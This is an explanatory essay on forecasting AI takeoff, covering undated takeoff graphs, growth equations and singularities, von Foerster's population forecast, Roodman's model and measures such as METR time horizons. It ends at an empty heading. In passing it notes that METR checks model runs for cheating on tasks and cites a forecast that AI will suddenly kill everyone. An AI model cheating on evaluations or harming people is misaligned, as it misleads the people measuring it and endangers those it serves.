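# Forecasting the pace of progress toward general AI: takeoff graphs without dates, forecasting methods and their record

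## What takeoff graphs show and what they leave out

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A timeline is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as general AI. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes much the same distinction between timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, and takeoff speeds, which concern what happens after that.

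Most forecasters spread their probability over many years and report the median, the date they think is equally likely to be too early or too late. A median of 2040 leaves half the probability on later dates, and a forecaster may put part of that half on general AI never arriving.

A takeoff graph is a drawing of AI capability against time. In the familiar ones, a curve stays low for a long time, bends upward, crosses a line marking human ability, and then climbs steeply. The time axis has no years, so a reader can learn the order in which the graph's author expects things to happen, but not whether they will happen in 2030 or 2300.

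### Bostrom's figure

The best-known takeoff graph comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced machine system against time. At a point on the left marked "now", the curve lies far below a horizontal line, the human baseline. The baseline is what a representative adult in a developed country can do with the information sources and technical aids available there. Bostrom fixes it at its 2014 level, so later improvements in people do not move it. The takeoff begins where the curve reaches this line.

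As its capability rises, a system may pass the crossover, the point beyond which most of its improvement comes from its own actions rather than other people's work. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last, so there is almost no feedback. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars, organised their thoughts and so on, a 10% gain across all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would then have reached the crossover.

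The graph has two higher levels. The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, also fixed at its present level. Strong superintelligence is vastly above that. The takeoff is complete when the curve reaches strong superintelligence, though the system may keep improving.

Bostrom labels the stretch of the time axis from now to the human baseline "time until takeoff", and the stretch from the human baseline to strong superintelligence "takeoff duration". He gives no number for either, and the width of each stretch on the page doesn't indicate how long it would last, since any drawing has to give it some width.

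In the text, Bostrom described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. (He left out weeks here but counted them as fast in the next chapter.) The same graph covers all three, although a century is about five million times as long as ten minutes. Decades would give governments time to negotiate treaties and train new experts. In months or a few years, they could use existing institutions but would have little time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, everything would depend on preparations made beforehand. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely but did not rule out a slow one.

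In 2014, the economist Robin Hanson objected on the blog Overcoming Bias that the curve belongs to a single project. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually beat people at nearly all mental tasks, but implausible that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from weaker than one person to stronger than everyone. Software gets better through many separate improvements, which firms usually sell to each other, so any feedback that speeds up one project should speed up its rivals nearly as much. Hanson also read the flat baselines as a sign that the rest of the world's tools barely improve during the takeoff. That reading seems mistaken, because Bostrom defined the baselines as fixed reference levels. This doesn't affect Hanson's main objection that one project's curve can be this steep only if the project out-innovates the rest of the world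 combined.

### Start date and duration

A takeoff's start date and its duration are separate quantities, and a forecaster can be confident about one while having no idea of the other. Suppose one person expects human-level AI in 2030 and then forty years of gradual improvement before strong superintelligence, while another expects human-level AI in 2090 and strong superintelligence a week later. The slow takeoff would end in 2070, twenty years before the fast one began. Both people could accept Bostrom's figure.

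The two quantities also require different evidence. Estimating when takeoff starts requires knowing how hard it is to build a machine of roughly human ability, while estimating how long it lasts requires knowing how hard it is to improve such a machine. On duration, Bostrom argues that a project could run its system on more computers and let it read what people have already written, and that success would attract money and researchers. These considerations help estimate how fast AI would advance from human level, but hardly help estimate the year that advance would begin. Bostrom even allows that AI research might look hopelessly lost until an unexpected breakthrough brings the goal within a few steps.

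The start date and duration of a takeoff may still be linked. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* includes the argument that a slow takeoff is more likely if general AI comes soon than if it comes late. If so, a forecaster who changes the start date should also reconsider the duration, although the link would not be enough to determine either one.

An author can therefore leave both out on purpose. Bostrom claims that if a machine reaches the human baseline, and if its own work then feeds into its further improvement, its capability will probably rise steeply. He says in the preface that the book does not argue that a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict its date precisely, though he thought it "somewhat likely" to come this century. A conditional claim like this doesn't need a date, just as a physicist can know that a stone takes about one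 second to fall five metres without knowing when anybody will drop it.

Bostrom's figure contains less information than the law of falling bodies because it lacks units of time as well as dates. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter, describes the curve's shape as probably an example, not a prediction. The case for a steep curve rests on the chapter's argument, which the summary sets out as a chain of premises, including some the chapter leaves unstated. One premise is that improving the system does not get much harder between the crossover and superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6* finds the argument unconvincing.

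A few pages later, Bostrom graphs a simple model of an intelligence explosion on a time axis marked in months before and after the crossover, starting eighty months before it. The time scale is based on the assumption that capability had been doubling every 18 months, roughly in line with past gains in hardware and software. The graph shows durations under that assumption, but the crossover could fall in any year.

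### Urban's and Alexander's drawings

Tim Urban drew the curve for general readers in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), on his blog Wait But Why. The post opens with a figure standing on a graph of human progress, just where the line turns almost vertical. The next drawing shows how that spot feels to the person standing there, with everything ahead blank because on a time graph "you can't see what's to your right". Somebody standing a century before the bend would have much the same view, so readers can't tell from the drawing how close the bend is.

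Urban does put numbers on the past, using a half-serious unit, the amount of progress that would make a time traveller die of shock. Urban estimates that this much progress took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, about 12,000 years once farming had begun, and a couple of hundred years after the Industrial Revolution. These figures are guesses about how imaginary people would react. They illustrate acceleration but don't establish how long the next interval will be. In the comments on Boing Boing's *“The Road to Superintelligence,” meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*, one reader complained that the graph had no units for human progress and that the time scale was "also rather vague", and another proposed a unit called the kiloadvance.

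Elsewhere in the essay, Urban ranks minds on a staircase, with ants and chimps below people and machines above. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes his claim that people could never comprehend what a machine two steps up can do, even if it tried to explain. The staircase has no time axis. In a passage that Kottke highlights in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), Urban describes a machine at the level of a "village idiot" that improves itself to Einstein's level, finds the work easier from there, and makes ever larger leaps at ever shorter intervals. He does not specify there whether the first leap takes an afternoon or thirty years.

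Scott Alexander drew three more undated curves on the blog Astral Codex Ten to explain a January 2023 report by Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. With no takeoff, AI does not speed up AI research, and the field advances at a constant rate. In a "slow" takeoff, early tools help researchers a little and later systems do most of the research, so progress accelerates gradually. In a "fast" takeoff, a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no stages in between.

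Alexander remarks that when the slow and fast drawings are overlaid, the slow curve is higher at every point, so in a sense the slow takeoff is the faster one. This is true only if the insight comes late enough. If it came next year, the fast curve would jump above the slow one and stay there until the slow one caught up.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the missing reference point

The comparison of slow and fast takeoff curves on one graph goes back to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that a slow takeoff, despite its name, would bring AI's large effects earlier than a fast one. If superintelligence arrives at the same time in both cases, the slow curve is higher in the years before it because weaker systems have already changed the economy.

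Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, went through the post line by line in a published chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) and called this way of putting it disingenuous. He argued that the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable "is not a fixed point in time", because its date depends on beliefs about how intelligence scales. People who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the large effects to come later, counting from 2021, than people who expected a fast one did. On Yudkowsky's corrected graph, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and it peaks later.

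Suppose a slow takeoff lasts four years and a fast one lasts a month. If both finish at the end of 2040, then in 2039 the slow world is already in upheaval while the fast world looks ordinary. If both begin in January 2040, the fast takeoff is over by March and the slow one has almost four years left. The curves have the same shapes in both cases and differ only in their positions on the time axis. Choosing between these cases requires a start date for each takeoff, and neither graph gives them.

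Yudkowsky's complaint about the graphs is correct, but it matters less for Christiano's question, which was what the world will look like shortly before superintelligence. It is reasonable to line the curves up at their end point for that purpose. Christiano expects upheaval by then because developers will probably have a slightly worse AI before they have an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky calls that last step invalid because a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but have not built spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will be working directly on usefulness.

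Christiano also offered a test that doesn't require a graph. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output currently doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Yudkowsky argued that no such four-year doubling would come first, expecting growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. The two therefore disagree about something observable, even without agreeing on dates. But the test concerns only the order of two events, so it doesn't predict when either will happen, and it can't show who is right while growth stays ordinary.

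The vertical axis is also a problem because capability has no agreed unit. Alexander, setting out Yudkowsky's side, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. IQ plotted on a logarithmic scale would be a straight line, but a graph of what people notice would jump suddenly. The choice of starting point matters as much, and by Alexander's account the takeoff Yudkowsky expected could last hours or years depending on that choice.

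Davidson's report avoids some of this by replacing the words "slow" and "fast" with an estimate of the time between two defined points. The interval begins when AI is capable of doing 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends when it is capable of doing all of them, whether or not employers have put it to use. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, also separates how fast AI improves from how fast its effect on the world grows. Davidson estimated the interval at about three years. Bostrom's takeoff starts only at human level, so its nearest equivalent is Davidson's guess of one to twelve months from general AI to AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Turning the three years into a date still requires knowing when AI reaches the 20% mark, and Alexander, writing about the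 report, was not sure that it hadn't already.

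## Why the shape of a growth curve does not fix its dates

An undated curve like Bostrom's can come from a very simple equation, and the equation makes it easy to see which numbers would supply the dates. Let A stand for capability on some numerical scale, and suppose that the speed at which AI improves depends on how capable it already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which capability A rises. The exponent r sets how strongly that speed depends on present capability. The rate constant k sets how much calendar time the curve takes.

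When r equals 1, the speed is proportional to capability, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, as with savings at a fixed interest rate. When r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took (about 0.71 when r is 1.5). Infinitely many doubling times that shrink in this way add up to a finite time, so capability passes every finite level before a definite moment. Mathematicians call that moment a finite-time singularity and the growth leading up to it hyperbolic.

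To find the moment, add up the time that each small gain takes. At speed kA^r, a gain of dA takes dA/(kA^r). Summing from the starting capability A₀ up to infinity gives, for r above 1,

t∗ = 1 / ((r − 1) · k · A₀^(r − 1))

and capability at any earlier time t is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t∗)^(1/(r − 1))

In the second formula, time appears only as the fraction t/t∗, and k appears only inside t∗. A change in k therefore stretches or shrinks the time axis and leaves the drawing identical. With A₀ = 1 and r = 1.5, the singularity comes after 2 years if k is 1 per year and after 20 years if k is 0.1:

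| Capability (start = 1) | Time to reach it, k = 1 | Time to reach it, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 100 | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| 10,000 | 1.98 years | 19.8 years |
| Singularity | 2 years | 20 years |

These two curves would look the same without numbers on the time axis. They differ in their initial growth rate, which is 100% a year for one and 10% for the other.

The date also depends on the exponent r. With k held at 1, lowering r from 1.5 to 1.1 moves the singularity from 2 years away to 10. At r = 1.05 it is 20 years away, at r = 1.01 it is 100, and at r = 1 it never happens. Errors of the same size in r can therefore shift the date by different amounts. If the true value is 1.1, a guess of 1.15 puts the date about three years too early, while a guess of 1.05 puts it ten years too late.

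The date of a finite milestone is less sensitive to r than the date of the singularity. With k = 1, a thousandfold gain in capability takes 1.9 years at r = 1.5, 5.0 years at r = 1.1 and 6.9 years at r = 1, where there is no singularity. Errors in k, however, affect both kinds of date equally. If k is ten times smaller, every date is ten times as far away.

### Where the exponent comes from

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worked through the mathematics of such curves to find what would have to be true for AI that improves AI to produce a singularity. He found the requirements stricter than recent economic models had implied.

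Those models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working at once may produce less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people, and let A be its computational efficiency, so that a quantity C of computing power supplies C × A units of research labour. Putting this in place of L gives

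dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β and k = δ · C^λ. The curve has a singularity if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The date also depends on how much computing power goes into research and how productive each unit of labour is. If λ were 1, a tenfold increase in C would bring the singularity in a tenth of the time without changing the shape of the curve.

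Ord points out that an equation about efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. The equation may still give a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely uncertainty about research returns spreads the possible dates of a singularity. It takes central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, which makes the exponent, λ/β, 1.39. (Ord limits λ to at most 1, so even its permitted range is unsettled.) If software quality is now doubling about every 4.5 months, these estimates put the singularity about 17 months away. But one published estimate of λ/β has a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09, and there is no singularity when the ratio is 1 or less. Using a probability distribution that matches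 this range, Li and colleagues get a 74% chance that a singularity exists. If it does, the median wait is still about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because waits grow without limit as the exponent approaches 1 from above. Li and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

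### Growth that accelerates without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, everything faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Replace kA^r with any positive function f(A). A gain of dA then takes dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is

t∗ = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which rises very slowly but without limit, so A is still finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, a pattern called double exponential growth. Raising the log in f(A) to any power above 1, even 1.01, makes the integral finite and produces a singularity.

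An equation of this form could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slightly with A, in proportion to log A. Ord admits that the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily push a real process out of it.

The integral runs to infinity, so we can't tell from measurements over a limited range whether it converges. Returns that look explosive or poor today may later weaken or improve. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. That is faster than exponential, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would be no singularity. Ord treats measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, which we should weigh together with how those returns are changing.

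Capability has no agreed unit, which further complicates such measurements. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is the logarithm of playing strength, so their strength has grown exponentially. A curve with a singularity still has one on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But the singularity can disappear on a scale with a maximum. For example, if the average time between a system's mistakes rises to infinity, its accuracy only rises to 100%.

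### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI research proceeds in rounds. A system helps design its successor, which developers must train and deploy before it can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains were. For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds have to finish before it, so the generation time must shrink toward zero, and do so fast enough. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their total grows without limit. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit into a single year. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about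 infinitely many steps. The only other requirement is that A grow without limit as the rounds go by, which it does even if each round adds the same small amount.

In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many are complete after four years. The whole series takes twice as long as the first doubling, so if the first took twenty years, the series would take forty.

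Generation times probably can't approach zero. According to Ord, some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that directs its work. Designing a better way to train the underlying model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they should soon run out of improvements on their own. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, also notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that rising validation costs may hold back growth.

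Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a continuous equation in which each improvement adds to research labour only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth is still fast. With the estimates above and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months. Capability that had grown tenfold would reach a hundred times its starting level six months later and ten thousand times that level six months after that.

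Ord expects that if generation time falls until it reaches a minimum, growth will speed up from its human pace, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off as capability nears some ceiling. The early part of this curve could look exactly like the approach to a singularity. To date the later phases, a forecaster would need to know how long a generation takes now and how short it can get. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

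In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord said that self-improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, but he didn't think that would make it safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and the growth curve would be the same except for a larger k.

### What early data can distinguish

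A forecaster has to estimate a curve's constants from past data, and several very different curves may fit that data. The table compares three that start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year. The hyperbola has r = 1.5 and reaches infinity in year 20. The S-shaped curve is a logistic, whose growth rate falls steadily as it nears its ceiling of 20.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
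| 2 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.62 |
| 15 | 4.48 | 16.0 | 4.07 |
| 19 | 6.69 | 400 | 5.60 |

After two years, the curves differ by about 1%, less than the error in most measurements of capability. The hyperbola diverges first. Halfway to its singularity, the S-curve is still within 4% of the exponential, so someone who had ruled out the hyperbola by then would still know almost nothing about the S-curve's ceiling. Fitting real data is harder than the table suggests, because the starting growth rate is also unknown, and an exponential with a slightly higher rate can look like the beginning of a hyperbola.

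Li and colleagues calculated how much data an ideal observer would need to tell steady exponential growth from acceleration with a 5% risk of error. Their observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows in advance both the initial rate and how strong the acceleration would be. Using the estimates above, if each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130, which takes about 7 months and leaves about 10 months before the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine, which takes 17 months on average and leaves less than two months. An observer who didn't know the initial rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues have not proved this.

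Forecasts based on short records also give wide ranges of dates. A reader's comment on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an early 2025 forecast of when AI would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters had a few data points from about one year. Their central date was December 2026, and their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The population singularity of November 2026

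A long record can mislead as well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal Science, used 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They knew that biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down, which gives an S-curve, and that such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles. People, they argued, can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the constants:

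N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation used above, r is about 2. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%. It gives an infinite population when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

The margin of error on that date was 5.5 years, so the fit could not have picked out a day. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek and notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* treated the equations as earnest and presented von Foerster as the latest person to foretell human extinction. Von Foerster's article was partly an argument for birth control. It said that the population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had, and proposed holding it constant by cutting the average family to just over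 two children.

Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that, using the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They put the error of their own 1960 forecast at about ten years, since they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, counting years from the time of Christ. Over that period, population was supposed to go from 3 billion to infinity.

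For a while, world population was higher than the formula predicted. The table compares the formula's predictions with population figures from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which also gives average growth rates for each decade.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth over next decade (per year) | Actual growth over next decade (per year) |
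|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.91% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.38% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | – | – |

Actual population was 13% above the formula in 1970 and still 6% above it in 1990. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its doomsday date. Population fell behind soon afterwards. DeLong (1998) put it at 6 billion, while the formula gave 6.4 billion.

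The growth rates show that the forecast had failed much earlier. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half. In the 1970s, growth was already slower than the formula required, but the fast growth of the 1960s had put population so far above the curve that it stayed there for about two more decades. Someone who checked only the population totals during those years would have thought the formula's forecasts were too low.

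The formula gave a world population of about 27 billion for 2020, when the actual figure was under 8 billion. Under the formula, population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population is still growing slowly.

### Kremer and Roodman on long-run growth

Kremer gave an economic explanation for the pattern von Foerster had fitted. Once somebody has made an invention, any number of people can use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and technology grows twice as fast. Through most of history, population rose to whatever level technology could feed. Together, these two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which means r = 2.

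Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years and found that each additional billion people came with about half a percentage point more annual population growth. Entering that slope and the 1990 population into the formula for t∗ gives a singularity about 36 years later, in 2026, but Kremer did not predict one. In a fuller version of his model, the technology that drove the acceleration eventually grows faster than population can, so incomes rise, richer parents have fewer children, and the acceleration ends. Two thousand years of population totals could hardly have revealed this, because few people had yet been rich enough for the effect to show.

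Kremer's estimates of the exponent also depended on which data he used. In one version of the test, r was about 2.4 with observations up to 1980 and about 1.9 with observations up to 1960. He advised treating these estimates with caution.

Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output growth had not slowed as much as population growth, and he thought output a better measure of the capacity to innovate. He also included random shocks, such as plagues and depressions, whose effects carry forward. Starting from output in 2019, he estimated that the median date at which the model reaches infinity is 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median is 2031 to 2063, not counting the additional spread from random shocks.

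Roodman also ran the fitted model from 10,000 BCE to see what other histories it could produce. The median date of the explosion was 1527. Among the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one and still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. All twenty runs used the same equation and constants, so chance alone moved the date by thousands of years.

The economy did not quite follow Roodman's model. When he fitted the model only to data before each point, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its projections, while the four figures since 1990 were all low. The nineteenth century was a sharper break than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

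Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. Like Ord, he points out that innovations take time to spread, which is enough to prevent a singularity. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively again, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. Under his model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That probability allows for random shocks, and the range of 16 years allows for error in estimating the constants, but both assume that the equation is right. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years likewise assumed that his equation was right.

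## Extrapolating measured progress to a date

The simplest way to put years on a takeoff graph is to measure AI progress, fit a trend to the measurements, and extend the trend until it reaches a level that matters. A forecaster might measure the length of the software projects that AI can complete, in human working time, find that it doubles every six months, and work out when it will reach a year. This method is easy to use because it requires no theory of why AI improves, but without such a theory it gives no sign of when the trend might change.

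### The time horizon

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timing them as they finish each task as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or its own testers' times.

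The model then attempts every task six times, using software that gives it access to tools. After checking the runs for cheating, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate as a function of task length. The curve is near 100% for very short tasks and falls toward zero for very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success averaged across two-hour tasks, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

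The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The people METR timed were new to the projects, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

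### The Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Averaging the scores would not work, because old models score zero on the hard benchmarks, new models score nearly 100% on the easy ones, and few models have taken all of them. The ECI instead uses item response theory, a method that designers of school and psychological tests developed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on the same scale:

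P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply P rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together so that the predicted probabilities fit the actual results as closely as possible. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. The ECI applies this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

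The formula does not fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. On this scale, Epoch scores GPT-4 at 126 (interval 115 to 133) and Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model of late 2025, at 154 (interval 152 to 158).

Pretraining loss is a narrower measure because it describes a language model only after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and successful actions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A word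 that the model gave a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that it gave a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over every word or word fragment in a long text. It is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction losses of the company's models on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text, so progress in prediction is what to track. On text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is at 0.761. Loss is logarithmic, and these values mean the models typically gave the correct next piece of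 text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though these gains look modest.

### The choice of vertical scale

As in Alexander's IQ example, whether growth in the time horizon looks steady or accelerating depends on the units. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, and that each doubling also doubles the model's odds of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

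| Month | Doublings so far | Horizon (hours) | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 18 | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 24 | 4 | 16 | 67% |
| 30 | 5 | 32 | 80% |
| 36 | 6 | 64 | 89% |

All three columns describe the same models, but the number of doublings rises in a straight line, the horizon in hours accelerates, and the success rate rises faster and faster until the middle of the table, then more slowly as it approaches 100%.

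The horizon reaches 16 hours in month 24 whichever column we plot, so the units don't change the date of a level we have already located. They do matter when a forecaster chooses which curve to extend. A straight line through the horizons at months 24 and 30 would give 48 hours for month 36, but the true figure is 64.

General capability lacks an agreed unit partly because test scores have no natural spacing. A point of IQ need not represent the same amount of intelligence at 90 as at 140, because the spacing comes from the test designers' statistical model. The ECI has the same problem. Pretraining loss, like reaction time, tends to improve with ability but isn't proportional to it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

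An hour of human work is not a fixed amount of difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In its estimates, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily for shorter and longer tasks. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

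The best models crossed this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in those two years may therefore come from the tasks. But growth did not slow afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 113 days, though both horizon estimates have wide margins of error.

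Different measures can also be distorted in the same way. Developers train their models on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, and benchmark designers pick problems that are hard but not impossible for current models. If the ECI and the time horizon both start rising faster, that is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it would be if the two measures were independent.

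### From a five-hour horizon to a work-year

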